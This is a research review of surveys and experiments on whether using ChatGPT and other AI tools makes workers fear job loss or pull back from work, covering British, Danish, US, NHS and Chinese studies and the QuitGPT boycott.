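Hartley and colleagues think that workers learn to fear generative AI by using it. If so, people randomly assigned to use ChatGPT should end up more worried than people who do the same work without it. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia ran this experiment in Britain in July 2023 (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024). Using ChatGPT made people like AI more but didn't make them more afraid for their jobs.

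### Three tasks, with or without ChatGPT

The researchers couldn't build ChatGPT into their survey, so they needed people who already had an account. In April and May 2023, YouGov asked 34,211 people whether they had one, and 5,350 (16%) did. YouGov recruited 1,041 working-age adults from this group. About two-thirds were men and four in five had a degree. Weighting the estimates to correct for this made little difference.

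They randomly assigned 504 people to a group that they encouraged to use ChatGPT (the ChatGPT group) and 537 to a group that they told not to (the control group). Both groups did the same three tasks:

- improve a badly spelled and harshly worded email about a workplace dispute
- judge how persuasive two texts of about 500 words were, which took opposite sides on a universal basic income
- answer three questions about a complex text, adapted from a practice test for American law schools

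The median participant finished the whole survey in about 28 minutes. YouGov paid twice its normal rate, and the best 10% in each group earned a bonus. After the tasks, everyone answered the same questions about their job, AI and government policy.

Not everyone followed the instructions. In a trial run, many members of a third group, which heard nothing about AI, used ChatGPT anyway. The main survey ended by asking for people's views in their own words, and ChatGPT probably wrote the answers of 37 people in the ChatGPT group and one in the control group. If some people in the ChatGPT group never opened it, or some in the control group did, the experiment understates the effect of actually using it. The researchers report that the results hold when they exclude the people who disobeyed.

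Both groups also knew the survey was about AI, so the experiment compares using ChatGPT with being asked not to use it, rather than with not thinking about AI at all.

### Insurance or concern for others

The researchers, who are political scientists, wanted to know how using AI affects what people want from the government. The standard theory treats social policy as insurance, so technology affects demand for it by making people feel at risk. Suppose a scheme costs a worker £600 a year in extra tax and pays her £10,000 if she loses her job. If she puts that risk at 5% a year, she gets back £500 a year on average, so she loses slightly (though she may still want the scheme for peace of mind). If ChatGPT convinces her that the risk is 10%, the expected payout rises to £1,000 and the scheme becomes a good deal.

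Surveys offer some support. Using data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Busemeyer and co-authors found that people who feared losing their job to technology were more likely to want help such as generous unemployment benefits or a tax on robots than spending on education or retraining. But people who already favour generous benefits might also be quicker to see their job as at risk.

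The second theory is that people care about what happens to others. Political scientists call such preferences "sociotropic". An office manager may expect to benefit from ChatGPT and still think some of her colleagues will lose their jobs through no fault of their own. She might then support retraining she doesn't expect to need. Her motives may be partly selfish, because high unemployment can also harm people who keep their jobs, for example by increasing crime.

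| After using ChatGPT | Insurance | Concern for others |
|---|---|---|
| Fear for one's own job | Rises | Does not rise |
| Views of AI | More negative | More positive |
| Support for social policy | Rises | Rises |

Haslberger and colleagues pre-registered only the insurance predictions, recording them before they collected the data. A result that fits an unregistered prediction is weaker evidence for the theory behind it, because it is easier to explain results after seeing them than to predict them.

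### What changed and what didn't

The researchers measured perceived threat with two questions about the next five years. One asked how likely it was that AI, software or a robot would replace the respondent's job. The other asked how likely respondents were to lose their job because they weren't good enough with new technology or because someone with better technological skills would replace them. The table counts people who said "likely" or "very likely", or who agreed with a statement:

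| | Control group (%) | Difference in ChatGPT group (points) | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, software or a robot will replace my job | 19.1 | −2.7 | ±4.7 |
| I will lose my job for lack of technological skill | 9.2 | +0.2 | ±3.5 |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7 | +8.8 | ±5.7 |
| AI has more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9 | +7.5 | ±6.1 |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6 | −8.3 | ±5.9 |
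| AI is a serious threat to humanity | 48.8 | −10.2 | ±6.1 |

On the first question, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about seven points to a rise of two, so half an hour with ChatGPT almost certainly didn't scare large numbers of these people. It could still have unsettled some of them slightly, because the researchers counted only those whose answers reached "likely". A designer who moved from "very unlikely" to "neither likely nor unlikely" would be counted the same as one who hadn't changed her mind.

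All four general attitudes became more favourable, by more than chance would normally produce. About 58% of the ChatGPT group still wanted the government to limit some forms of AI. The researchers asked these questions straight after the tasks, so they can't tell whether the change lasted or whether people went on to use ChatGPT more.

Fear may not have risen because people found ChatGPT useful and didn't go on to think that it could replace them, or because they weren't impressed by it. The researchers favour the first explanation because the vast majority of people who used it rated it useful. But in their open-ended answers, the ChatGPT group wrote slightly more than the control group about AI's limitations. Both explanations could be true of the same person. Someone who has just used ChatGPT to fix an email, and then corrected two of its sentences, may find it useful and also think that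 a person still needs to check its work.

One subgroup, people without a degree, did become more afraid. In the control group, 6% of them thought they would probably lose their job for lack of technological skill, compared with 14% in the ChatGPT group. Among graduates, the share was 11% in the control group and 8% in the ChatGPT group.

The researchers made eight comparisons, looking for differences by gender, education, age and occupation on both job questions. If the comparisons were independent and there were no real differences, at least one would still pass the usual 5% test about 34% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸). The difference by education also passes a stricter 1% test, which at least one of the eight would do by luck about 8% of the time. It may well be real, but only 213 people in the sample had no degree. If it is real, ChatGPT made people without degrees more afraid of people who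 can use AI better than they can, which is different from being afraid that AI will do their job.

### More support for training

The researchers used a five-point scale to ask whether the government should be responsible for three things. The ChatGPT group scored 0.21 points higher than the control group on training for everyone who wants to improve their skills, where the control group averaged 4.13. It also scored 0.14 points higher on a job for everyone who wants one and 0.13 points higher on a decent standard of living for the unemployed, but those two differences are borderline significant.

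The result for the unemployed also depends on who was in the sample. Men's support rose by about 0.3 points and women's fell by about the same amount, so the two effects would cancel out in a group with equal numbers of men and women. Support for training rose among men and hardly changed among women. The journal version, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia's *Rage against the machine?* (2025), makes a narrower claim in its abstract than the working paper did. According to the abstract, using AI strengthens support for "activating" policy, which helps people find or keep work, for example through retraining.

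People in the ChatGPT group also placed themselves about a third of a point further left on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers doubt that half an hour of office tasks changed anyone's basic politics. They asked about left and right after the policy questions, so people who had just endorsed government training may have wanted to sound consistent.

The insurance theory fails here because support for social policy rose without a rise in perceived threat. That doesn't establish the second theory, since the researchers never asked whether participants expected *other people* to lose their jobs. A simpler explanation is that people who have just found ChatGPT useful would like a free course in using it. They could support training because they want to improve their own skills, without fearing for their jobs.

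The open-ended answers also give little support to the concern-for-others theory. The researchers used software to sort the answers into three themes, and the ChatGPT group gave 1.3 percentage points less space to job losses and the help that people would need. If they had become more concerned about others, they should have written more about this theme, though the researchers suggest that they may have supported help while doubting that many would need it.

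### Telling people about automation

Most earlier experiments told people about automation instead of letting them use it. Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019) summarises three of these experiments, by Baobao Zhang, in which making people more aware of automation didn't increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), participants also kept their views on immigration and trade after seeing evidence that automation was a much bigger risk to jobs. Haslberger and colleagues note that the information did change people's factual beliefs about the risk.

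Menon and Zhang's later experiment with forecasts that AI would threaten jobs had a similar result. UC Merced reports that the forecasts didn't change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

An average effect of zero can hide opposite effects on different people. Arntz and Blesse (2024) gave a random group scientific information about how automation was likely to affect the labour market, and their worry fell. The information also changed their policy demands, but in opposite directions depending on what they had believed beforehand.

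*Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) reports a Spanish experiment that gives the best evidence on what frightened workers want. It surveyed 3,100 people in the workforce in late 2018. A random third first answered questions about how technology might affect their own job prospects. The questions mentioned both lost jobs and new ones. The other participants answered similar questions about trade or the environment, or none at all. Everyone then gave their views on policy.

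Thinking about technology made people somewhat more likely to want the government to slow its adoption at work. The researchers had asked only the technology group how pessimistic they were about technology, so they trained a program on those answers to predict everyone else's pessimism from traits such as age, occupation and politics. The effect came from the people the program classed as pessimists. Their support for unemployment benefits and social services did not clearly change, which again counts against the insurance theory.

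In the group that answered no extra questions, 66% wanted the government to speed up the adoption of technology and under 5% wanted the government to slow it down.

The Spanish researchers reminded people of a possible threat by having them think about technology, which made them keener on slowing it down, while the British researchers gave people a helpful tool, ChatGPT, which made them less keen on limits. These results are compatible, because the same person could easily react in both ways, for example after reading about lay-offs one day and enjoying ChatGPT on another.

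Messages about AI and jobs can also affect politics. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* reports that the more strongly people believe AI replaces workers, the less they take part in political debates about future technology. They are also disengaging, but from public life rather than from the tool or the job.

A different experiment compared information and experience directly. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes how Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv gave more than 1,500 workers paid online tasks. Either a human manager or an algorithm assigned each person's task. Some workers also read expert comments on AI's benefits or risks as part of the job.

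Working for the algorithm didn't change people's views on whether governments should use AI in decisions about policing or welfare, even when the algorithm had turned them down for the better-paid task. The expert comments did, and the change was still there days later. Workers who had been sceptical of AI became more supportive after reading about its benefits.

This seems to contradict the British finding that experience changed attitudes. But the British participants used AI as a tool, while in Margalit and Raviv's study AI made a decision about the workers. The outcomes also differed, and a worker's opinion of AI in policing is almost no evidence of whether she fears for her job.

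Workers whom the algorithm had assigned did report less satisfaction, and they put less effort into the task. This is a small, short-term case of disengagement from work, and random assignment means that the algorithm caused it. Fear of losing a job probably had little to do with it, because the task lasted only minutes. Some workers' comments suggest that they thought an algorithm couldn't judge what they were capable of.

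### Why heavier users can still be more afraid

The British result and the American link between heavier use and fear can both be right, for several reasons.

In the American survey, people who used AI for ten more hours a week put their chance of losing their job to it 3.2 points higher. If AI use caused all of that difference, and fear rises steadily with use, half an hour a week would add about 0.16 points. The British experiment's margin of error on the most similar question was 4.7 points. The two surveys used different scales, but as a rough guide, the experiment would have needed about 900,000 participants to reduce its margin to 0.16 points. It could easily have missed the American effect even if that effect is real.

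This matters less if a single shock can change people's minds. Someone might see ChatGPT do a day's work in a minute and change her mind within the half hour. The experiment is good evidence against such a shock among people who already had accounts, but some of them may have been shocked months earlier, when they first tried ChatGPT.

**Early adopters.** People who had signed up for ChatGPT by spring 2023 were probably more curious about AI than most, and 62% of the control group already expected to benefit from it. But only 30% of participants used ChatGPT at least once a week, and 23% said they never used it. When the researchers left out frequent users, perceived threat still didn't rise. The experiment doesn't show how people without an account would have reacted. In Stoeckel's survey two years later, about half of British non-users saw generative AI only as a threat to their job security,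 so they may have had very different views to begin with.

The free version of ChatGPT in July 2023 ran on GPT-3.5, which made frequent mistakes and is far less capable than today's models. Most of the account holders YouGov found didn't pay for ChatGPT. Participants who thought a person still needed to check AI's work were right at the time. The University of St. Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) notes that people may see more risk to their own jobs as AI improves and companies use it more.

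There are signs that this has happened among office workers. In the ChatGPT group in 2023, about 14% of professionals and managers thought technology would probably replace their job within five years, compared with 21% of other workers. By the summer of 2026, Jacobs found white-collar workers more likely than manual and service workers to expect replacement. Her survey covered four countries and a ten-year period, so the levels aren't comparable, but the more worried group had changed.

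All three British tasks involved reading or writing, and Americans who used AI for writing tended to be less afraid than those who used it for programming. Also, the harder the task, the more participants said they never did anything similar at work. A nurse who watches ChatGPT answer law-school questions learns little about whether it could replace a nurse. A better test would give people tasks from their own jobs, such as a contract for a paralegal or a broken program for a developer.

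Some workers may use AI more because they fear for their jobs. Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, surveyed a representative sample of the US workforce and found that people who feared losing their job to robots or AI were more likely to intend to retrain, change occupation or join a union. They also report that the perceived risk itself has a causal effect on people's intentions at work. Learning to use ChatGPT is an obvious way to retrain, so the American pattern could partly reflect fear leading to use. The British experiment rules this out because it assigned ChatGPT use at random.

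Fear may lead people to use AI rather than disengage from it, but Golin and Rauh measured only intentions.

Time alone is enough to reconcile the two results, so we don't need to decide which of the other reasons matters most. Separating the effects of those reasons would take a longer experiment. Researchers could give a random half of a company's staff an AI tool for six months, ask all staff at the start and end for the percent chance that they will lose their job to AI, and record what people used the tool for.

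Haslberger's next study, *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?*, is an experiment with 3,000 people in the United States and 3,000 in Germany. Participants watch videos in which experts predict AI's effects on the economy, or videos that simulate meeting AI as a co-worker or a competitor. The conference abstract gives no results. The study should help to show whether it matters if people meet AI as a helper or a rival, but watching a video is closer to the older information experiments than to using ChatGPT.

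## Why people say they avoid or limit AI: Denmark and Britain

Researchers asked people in Denmark in 2023–24 and in Britain in 2026 why they avoid or limit AI, which an experiment that gives people ChatGPT for half an hour can't show. Fear of losing a job wasn't among the most common answers in either survey, but people may not admit to fear, or may call it something else.

### Danish workers in ChatGPT's first year

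The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard worked with Denmark's national statistics agency to survey workers between November 2023 and January 2024. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2024) covers workers in 11 occupations in which ChatGPT could speed up some of the work, including accountants, customer service workers, journalists, teachers and software developers.

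Every Dane has a digital mailbox for official post, so the agency could invite 100,000 workers directly, and about 18,000 gave complete answers. The researchers used the agency's records of age, job history, earnings and wealth to check that the people who answered resembled those who didn't. They also randomly varied the reward for taking part, to see whether people who needed more persuading gave different answers, and their findings held up. This is a much better sample than an opt-in panel, but it leaves out less exposed workers such as builders and nurses.

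A year after ChatGPT's release, 41% of these workers had used it for work, and 29% had done so in the previous two weeks. The share who had ever used it for work ranged from 65% of marketing professionals to 12% of financial advisers. Almost all the workers had heard of ChatGPT, so lack of awareness doesn't explain why most hadn't used it for work. Women were 16 percentage points less likely to have done so than men in the same occupation, and workers were about 7 points less likely to have done so than colleagues ten years younger.

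### Why not use a tool that halves the time?

Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers about six typical tasks in their occupation, such as writing articles if they were journalists. For each task, they asked whether ChatGPT could halve the time the worker needed without lowering the quality, and whether the worker expected to use it for that task in the next two weeks. If a worker said it could halve the time but didn't expect to use it, they asked why.

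Workers said that ChatGPT could halve their time on about 32 tasks in every 100. Of those 32, they:

- intended to use ChatGPT for about 7
- didn't expect to do about 7 in the next two weeks, with or without ChatGPT
- expected to do about 18 without ChatGPT

The question about reasons therefore concerns fewer than a fifth of all tasks. Workers could tick several answers:

| Reason for not using ChatGPT | Share who gave it |
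|---|---|
| I would need training first | 42% |
| My employer restricts its use | 36% |
| I fear that it will make me redundant, or that I will become dependent on it | Under 9% |

The list also included worries about confidential data, less enjoyment of the task and "other".

The two most common reasons hardly count as choosing to disengage. A financial adviser whose bank bans ChatGPT hasn't chosen to avoid it, and a teacher who says she needs training may want to use it.

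The researchers point out that some of the workers who said they needed training may simply have been reluctant. ChatGPT takes no special skill to try, and people who had tried it were 28% less likely to say they needed training. The researchers also offered workers a free sheet of examples of how to use ChatGPT in their jobs. In the control group, 55% asked for it but only 18% opened it.

In a video for Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, Humlum says that workers "do not seem to fear ChatGPT". The survey supports the narrower claim that few workers who see ChatGPT as useful give fear as a reason for not using it. A worker who feared for her job but planned to use ChatGPT for every task it could speed up would not have been asked the question.

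The question also misses workers who say that ChatGPT wouldn't save them much time. A frightened journalist might persuade himself that it writes badly, and the researchers would then not ask him why he avoids it. There is some evidence against this being common. Workers who had never used ChatGPT said that it could halve their time on 30.6% of their tasks, compared with 32.6% among those who had used it. If many people talked ChatGPT down to justify avoiding it out of fear, the gap should be wider.

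### Where fear matters more

Fear mattered more in some occupations. The researchers' first analysis of the same answers breaks the reasons down by occupation, and its overall figures differ from the published ones by only about a point:

| Reason (%) | Customer service | Journalists | Teachers | Software developers | Financial advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need training | 34 | 48 | 64 | 26 | 38 |
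| Employer restrictions | 29 | 23 | 6 | 48 | 55 |
| Less enjoyment of the task | 17 | 22 | 25 | 10 | 7 |
| Fear of being replaced | 16 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Fear of becoming dependent | 15 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 5 |

These figures come from the control group only, roughly 550 workers per occupation before leaving out those who had no such task. A difference of two or three points between occupations could easily be chance, but customer service workers stand out. Between 16% and 31% of them cited fear of dependence, fear of being replaced or both, depending on how much the two groups overlapped. The higher figure is almost as large as the share who cited training. Answering customers' questions is an obvious job for a chatbot, so their fear is easy to understand.

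Software developers are also highly exposed to AI but rarely gave fear of being replaced as a reason. They also faced fewer obstacles of any kind. Of the developers who saw large time savings, 35% faced at least one obstacle, compared with 82% of financial advisers.

Journalists and teachers were much more likely to say that ChatGPT would take the pleasure out of a task than to say it would take their job. They may be avoiding the tool because they like their work, like the contract administrator who still makes her own slides.

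### What happened when employers removed the obstacles

If a lack of training and employer restrictions really keep people from using AI, more should use it once their employer offers training and lifts the restrictions, but little should change if people mostly gave those reasons to hide fear.

The researchers repeated the survey in November and December 2024, this time asking about all AI chatbots. The 25,000 respondents worked at 7,000 workplaces. According to Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, most employers in the 11 occupations had by then taken some step to promote chatbots.

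| What the employer did | Have used a chatbot at work | Use one daily |
|---|---|---|
| No encouragement, company chatbot or training | About 40% | About 7% |
| All three | 93% | 28% |

Even where the employer did everything to promote chatbots, 7% of workers had never used one at work. The share who refused outright may be lower, since some of these workers may have had no use for one. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that employers' investments narrowed the gaps in use between demographic groups. Women had been more likely than men to say in the first survey that they needed training, and the narrower gaps also suggest that the need was real.

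But employers weren't chosen at random, and a company that buys its own chatbot and trains staff to use it probably employs people who were already keener to use one. Workers may also take encouragement as an order. A frightened worker who tries the company chatbot once because her manager expects it counts towards the 93%.

The 2024 survey can't distinguish willing workers from reluctant ones, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that workers whose companies encouraged chatbots were more likely to report benefits, including greater job satisfaction. This makes it less likely that most of them used chatbots reluctantly.

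In an experiment within the first survey, the researchers told a randomly chosen group of workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save on their tasks. The workers' own estimates moved towards the experts' and remained closer two weeks later, but these workers didn't use ChatGPT more than the others. The researchers see this as confirmation that obstacles such as restrictions and the need for training limit its use.

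But the information was unlikely to have much effect either way, because it closed only about 15% of the gap between the workers' estimates and the experts'. The estimates were also only weakly correlated with use (0.19).

Humlum and Vestergaard found no evidence that chatbots had led to the feared redundancies in these occupations by December 2024. They linked the survey answers to monthly records of pay and hours and compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers who didn't. The average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and they could rule out effects larger than 2%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots didn't cut more jobs or hire fewer young workers than other workplaces. Early-career employment in exposed occupations did fall in Denmark, as in the United States, but employers that had adopted chatbots did not account for the fall. These results cover only two years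 and the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which were much weaker than today's.

### British adults who limit their use

The British survey is more recent and covers the whole adult population. The polling company Deltapoll questioned 2,055 UK adults on 12–15 June 2026 for King's College London's Digital Futures Institute and Responsible AI UK, a research programme. *AI: the growing UK pushback* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42% said they deliberately limit how much AI they use, including some who are positive about it.

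King's College London names the two most common reasons. Concern about data privacy, security and compliance came first, at 29%, and a preference for doing work the way it is currently done came second, at 22%. The announcement doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all adults or of the 42%, which makes a large difference:

| Reason | Published share | Share of all adults, if only limiters answered | Share of limiters, if the 29% and 22% are of all adults |
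|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, security and compliance | 29% | 12% | Up to 69% |
| Prefer the current way of working | 22% | 9% | Up to 52% |

If the list of reasons included job fears, they ranked third at best, and no more than 22% chose them. If that 22% is a share of the people who limit their use, at most 9% of all adults chose job fears. If it is a share of all adults, as many as half of the people who limit their use could have chosen them, so the survey doesn't establish that such fears are rare.

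Both reasons, as worded, fit employees better than other people. A pensioner who uses ChatGPT for recipes has no compliance rules to worry about and no job to lose. If pensioners were among the respondents, the share citing job fears would be lower than among workers alone.

Accounts of the survey differ on the role of skills. King's College London writes that a lack of skills is not why people choose not to use AI, while Devlin and colleagues write more cautiously that rejection is "not simply" due to a lack of skills. *The Imminent Burst*, in the university's student newspaper Roar News, reports that people commonly reject AI because it doesn't work the way they would like or because they can't write good prompts. The more cautious wording is compatible with both other accounts and fits the Danish survey better, where the most common reason was the need for training.

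The top reasons could also differ because the Danish workers were explaining why they wouldn't use ChatGPT for a particular task, while the British adults were explaining why they limit AI in general. Privacy mattered in both countries. Depending on the occupation, 21% to 41% of the Danish workers who gave reasons said they were worried about confidential data.

In British polling for the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that wants Britain to adopt AI faster, the most common barrier was a lack of trust in what AI produces (38%). Privacy and ethical standards were other leading concerns. YouGov also found that Britons were especially concerned about privacy and trust. In a survey of students reported by The Decoder, nearly a quarter said that AI's ecological impact keeps them from using it.

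### Young people use AI more and limit it more

Members of Gen Z (born from the late 1990s) were more likely than millennials and baby boomers to use AI regularly, but also more likely to limit their use. A majority were worried about the risks. They were overwhelmingly confident that they could use AI, so a lack of skill is probably not why they held back.

Part of the explanation may be that people can only limit something they use. A 70-year-old who has never opened a chatbot could truthfully say that he doesn't limit his use, while a student who plans every essay with ChatGPT but writes the essays herself would say that she limits hers. If many non-users answered like the 70-year-old, deliberate limiting would be most common among the groups that use AI most, even if those groups were no more reluctant to use it than others.

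Young people are also more worried about their jobs in several recent surveys. As with the April survey by King's, though, we can't say that fear is why they limit their use of AI without knowing whether the worried ones are the ones who limit it.

One person wrote in the June survey, "although I use it every day I really wish it wasn't a thing". About 70% of adults thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to. Many people may therefore limit their use of AI because they want to avoid it but believe they can't.

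The share of adults who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, according to King's College London. If both samples had about 2,000 people, a 4-point rise is only just larger than chance would normally produce.

### Could other answers be hiding fear?

A bookkeeper who says she prefers her current way of working may like her spreadsheets or distrust a chatbot's sums. Or she may fear that a chatbot will one day do the books without her. Ticking "I prefer my current way" may then be easier than admitting to that fear, which can feel like admitting she is replaceable.

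A list of answers can also overstate how common a fear is. Someone who has never thought of ChatGPT as a threat may tick "I fear that it will make me redundant" because the option is there and sounds sensible.

Another reason to believe people who say that fear isn't what stops them is that refusing to use ChatGPT does little to protect a job. If a customer service worker won't use it, her employer can still buy a chatbot to answer customers, and she'll know less about the technology than her colleagues do. Refusal makes sense as self-protection mainly if her own use would help build her replacement, for instance by showing her manager how much the tool can do, or if enough colleagues refuse with her.

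Researchers can estimate how many people hold back an embarrassing answer without asking anyone to admit to it. They give a random half of the sample four ordinary reasons for limiting AI and ask only how many apply. The other half get the same four plus "I fear it will take my job". If the first group reports 1.6 reasons on average and the second 1.8, then about 20% of people have the fifth reason, though nobody has revealed which ones they counted. With 1,000 people in each group and a typical spread of one reason, the margin of error is about 9 points either way. That is imprecise, but it would show whether the true figure is closer to 9% or to 40%.

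### What NHS staff wrote and what they said

Open questions avoid one weakness of lists, since people answer in their own words. Sides, Kbaier and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging trust gaps*, asked staff in NHS primary care, which includes GP surgeries, about barriers to accepting AI. Between February and September 2023, 133 people completed an online survey, and nine of them also gave interviews. The same concerns came up far more often in conversation than in writing:

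| Concern | Written answers | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Job security | 13% (15 of 118) | 7 of 9 |
| AI's lack of empathy | 16% | 6 of 9 |
| Unequal care for patients | 3% | 7 of 9 |

Concern about losing jobs rose from 13% in the written answers to seven in nine in the interviews, probably because people had written whatever came to mind first. In the interviews they had more time, and the interviewer showed them four examples of what AI can do, which may have brought more concerns to mind. Reluctance to admit a fear of losing their jobs wouldn't explain why concern about unequal care rose even more, since wanting patients to get equal treatment isn't embarrassing.

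Nine volunteers are also too few for a reliable percentage. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 45% to 94%.

The staff were describing barriers to AI in the NHS, not their own reasons for avoiding it. One interviewee, who was working on a project to automate visual assessments, described his colleagues' fear rather than his own. He said their first reaction was to ask, "Why are you building your own replacement?" Among frontline staff in the survey, 44% said they would be willing to use AI if others did.

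Open answers suggest that a short list or a single text box can miss job fears and much else, but they don't show that these fears keep people from using AI.

### Leaving ChatGPT over a military contract

People can also give up ChatGPT for reasons unrelated to their own work. The clearest case is QuitGPT, a boycott that grew quickly after OpenAI signed a deal with the US military in February 2026.

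Anthropic, a rival AI company, had been in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on using its AI for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that OpenAI then announced its own deal with the Pentagon, which had agreed to limits similar to Anthropic's. But the QuitGPT campaign said in a statement quoted by Euronews (2026) that OpenAI would let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", including killer robots and mass surveillance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said that the company was working on clarifications and that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services under the deal.

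The organisers call themselves "democracy activists", according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI faces backlash over Pentagon deal; QuitGPT movement arises*. They also objected to political donations, including $25 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave to a group aligned with Donald Trump. These grievances are about war, surveillance and politics rather than jobs.

The size of the boycott is uncertain. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports QuitGPT's claim that more than 2.5 million people had cancelled their subscription, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott on social media, so the figure counts people who only shared a post. NDTV's *Over 2.5 Million Users Boycott ChatGPT* reports it as 2.5 million users who have left. Even if that were true, it would be under 0.3% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million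 weekly users.

NDTV also reports that the number of Americans uninstalling ChatGPT rose by 295% from one day to the next. This is better evidence that some people acted, but without the starting number we can't tell how many.

Many boycotters probably went on using AI. QuitGPT urged people to switch to other assistants it considered better for privacy, and Anthropic's Claude overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, as Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) reports. Measuring disengagement by cancelled ChatGPT accounts would therefore count people who switched to Claude and used it just as much.

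## Employees who expect to be replaced: do they withdraw from work?

People who expect AI to replace them may keep using it but withdraw from their job. Hui Yang (2026), in *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior*, surveyed 443 employees three times over eight weeks. Those who saw a higher risk of replacement were more likely to say later that they held back effort or thought of leaving. On average, though, employees reported little of either, and the survey can't show that the fear came first.

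### Likelihood and severity

Yang, an education researcher in Shanghai, treats perceived replacement risk as a combination of how likely people think AI is to replace their occupation and how bad they think the consequences would be. Respondents rate six statements from 1 to 5. Three are about likelihood, such as "My occupation has a high risk of being replaced by AI", and three are about the severity of the consequences.

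The statements set no time limit, and they concern the occupation rather than the respondent's own job. An accountant who expects AI to replace accountants in twenty years can agree with them even if she will have retired by then.

Yang's first study built this scale. She started with eight statements, mostly adapted from existing questionnaires, and asked eight experts (academics, doctoral students and personnel managers) to rate their relevance. After a pilot survey, whose size she doesn't report, she dropped two statements because answers to them didn't fit well with answers to the rest. Agreeing with either of those two meant seeing less risk. Without them, people who tend to agree with any statement can score as worried even if they aren't.

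The score is the average of the six answers, so it is hard to tell whether a result comes from expecting replacement or from having a lot to lose. A surgeon who is sure that AI will never replace surgeons, but thinks it would be a disaster if it did, would answer 1 to the likelihood statements and 5 to the severity statements. She would score 3, close to the average in Yang's main survey (3.11). Multiplying likelihood by severity would give her 5 out of a possible 25.

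### Why a threat might make people pull back

Yang combines two theories. One is identity threat theory, from research on organisations. Petriglieri (2011), in *Under Threat*, defines an identity threat as an experience that a person takes as a sign of possible harm to an identity's value, its meanings or its enactment (how the person lives it out). All three could happen to a translator as machine translation improves:

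- Her identity loses value if clients stop respecting a skill that a free program seems to have.
- Its meaning changes if she spends her days correcting a program's sentences and is no longer sure what a translator is.
- She can't enact it if nobody sends her anything to translate.

People whose identity is threatened may distance themselves from the source of the threat, for example by pulling out of a project that uses AI. Yang predicts on this basis that threatened employees will withdraw. But *Exploring the social identity threat response framework*, which analysed 84 personal accounts, found that some people took constructive action, some asked for help and some ignored the threat.

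Technology threat avoidance theory describes how people respond to malicious software. Liang and Xue (2010) tested it on computer users in *Understanding security behaviors in personal computer usage*. In the theory, people first judge how likely the software is to harm them and how severe the harm would be. If they see a threat, they judge whether they can avoid it by considering whether the safeguard works, what it costs and whether they are able to use it. If they think they can avoid the threat, they try to. If not, they try to manage their feelings about it.

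The theory doesn't transfer easily to jobs. Installing an antivirus program removes the threat, but putting less effort into a job does nothing to stop AI from taking that job. The closest equivalents to antivirus software are learning new skills or moving to a safer occupation. *Malware Avoidance Motivations and Behaviors* (2016) surveyed 486 computer users and found that those who were more confident that they could protect themselves were more motivated to avoid the threat. Yang, by contrast, predicts that confident employees will withdraw less. Both can be true if people withdraw when they don't believe they can avoid the threat, but then withdrawal isn't really the avoidance that the theory describes.

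*Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence* (Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl, 2022) surveyed 164 medical students and 42 physicians between 2017 and 2019, before ChatGPT was released. Participants read about "Sherlock", a system modelled on IBM's Watson that recommends treatments. The researchers distinguished a threat to doctors' expert status from a threat to their control over their work. When they analysed both threats together, only the threat to control clearly predicted resistance to the system. Students resisted it more than physicians did (3.58 against 3.13 on a five-point scale).

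The researchers measured resistance by whether doctors agreed with statements such as "I do not want Sherlock to change the way I make clinical decisions", so the doctors were pulling back from the tool, at least in attitude, rather than from medicine. Some of what the researchers counted as identity threat was also concern for patients. One statement was about doctors becoming less able to treat their patients well, and a doctor could agree with it without worrying about her own standing.

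### Three waves, four weeks apart

For the main study, Yang recruited people through social media such as WeChat and encouraged them to share the survey link with friends and colleagues. Participants needed a full-time job and at least a year's experience. Yang doesn't name the country, but most of them probably worked in China, where most WeChat users live.

| Wave | Questionnaires returned | What Yang measured |
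|---|---|---|
| First | 520 | Perceived replacement risk, confidence with technology, personal details |
| Second, four weeks later | 482 | Professional identity, meaningfulness of work, job insecurity |
| Third, after another four weeks | 451 | Withdrawal behaviour |

Yang analysed answers from 443 people after removing incomplete and extreme responses. About 92% had a degree and 90% were between 20 and 40, so the sample is far from representative of workers in general. It is also slightly odd in that it included 100 people in agricultural occupations, at least 65 of whom must have had a degree, since only 35 people in the whole sample lacked one.

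Yang measured withdrawal with four statements from *Employee Substance Use and On-the-Job Behaviors* (Lehman and Simpson, 1992), a study of city employees in the south-western United States. One is "I put less effort into my job than I could have", and another is about thoughts of leaving. Respondents rated the statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the average was 2.00, which indicates disagreement. People may have overstated their effort, even though the survey was anonymous.

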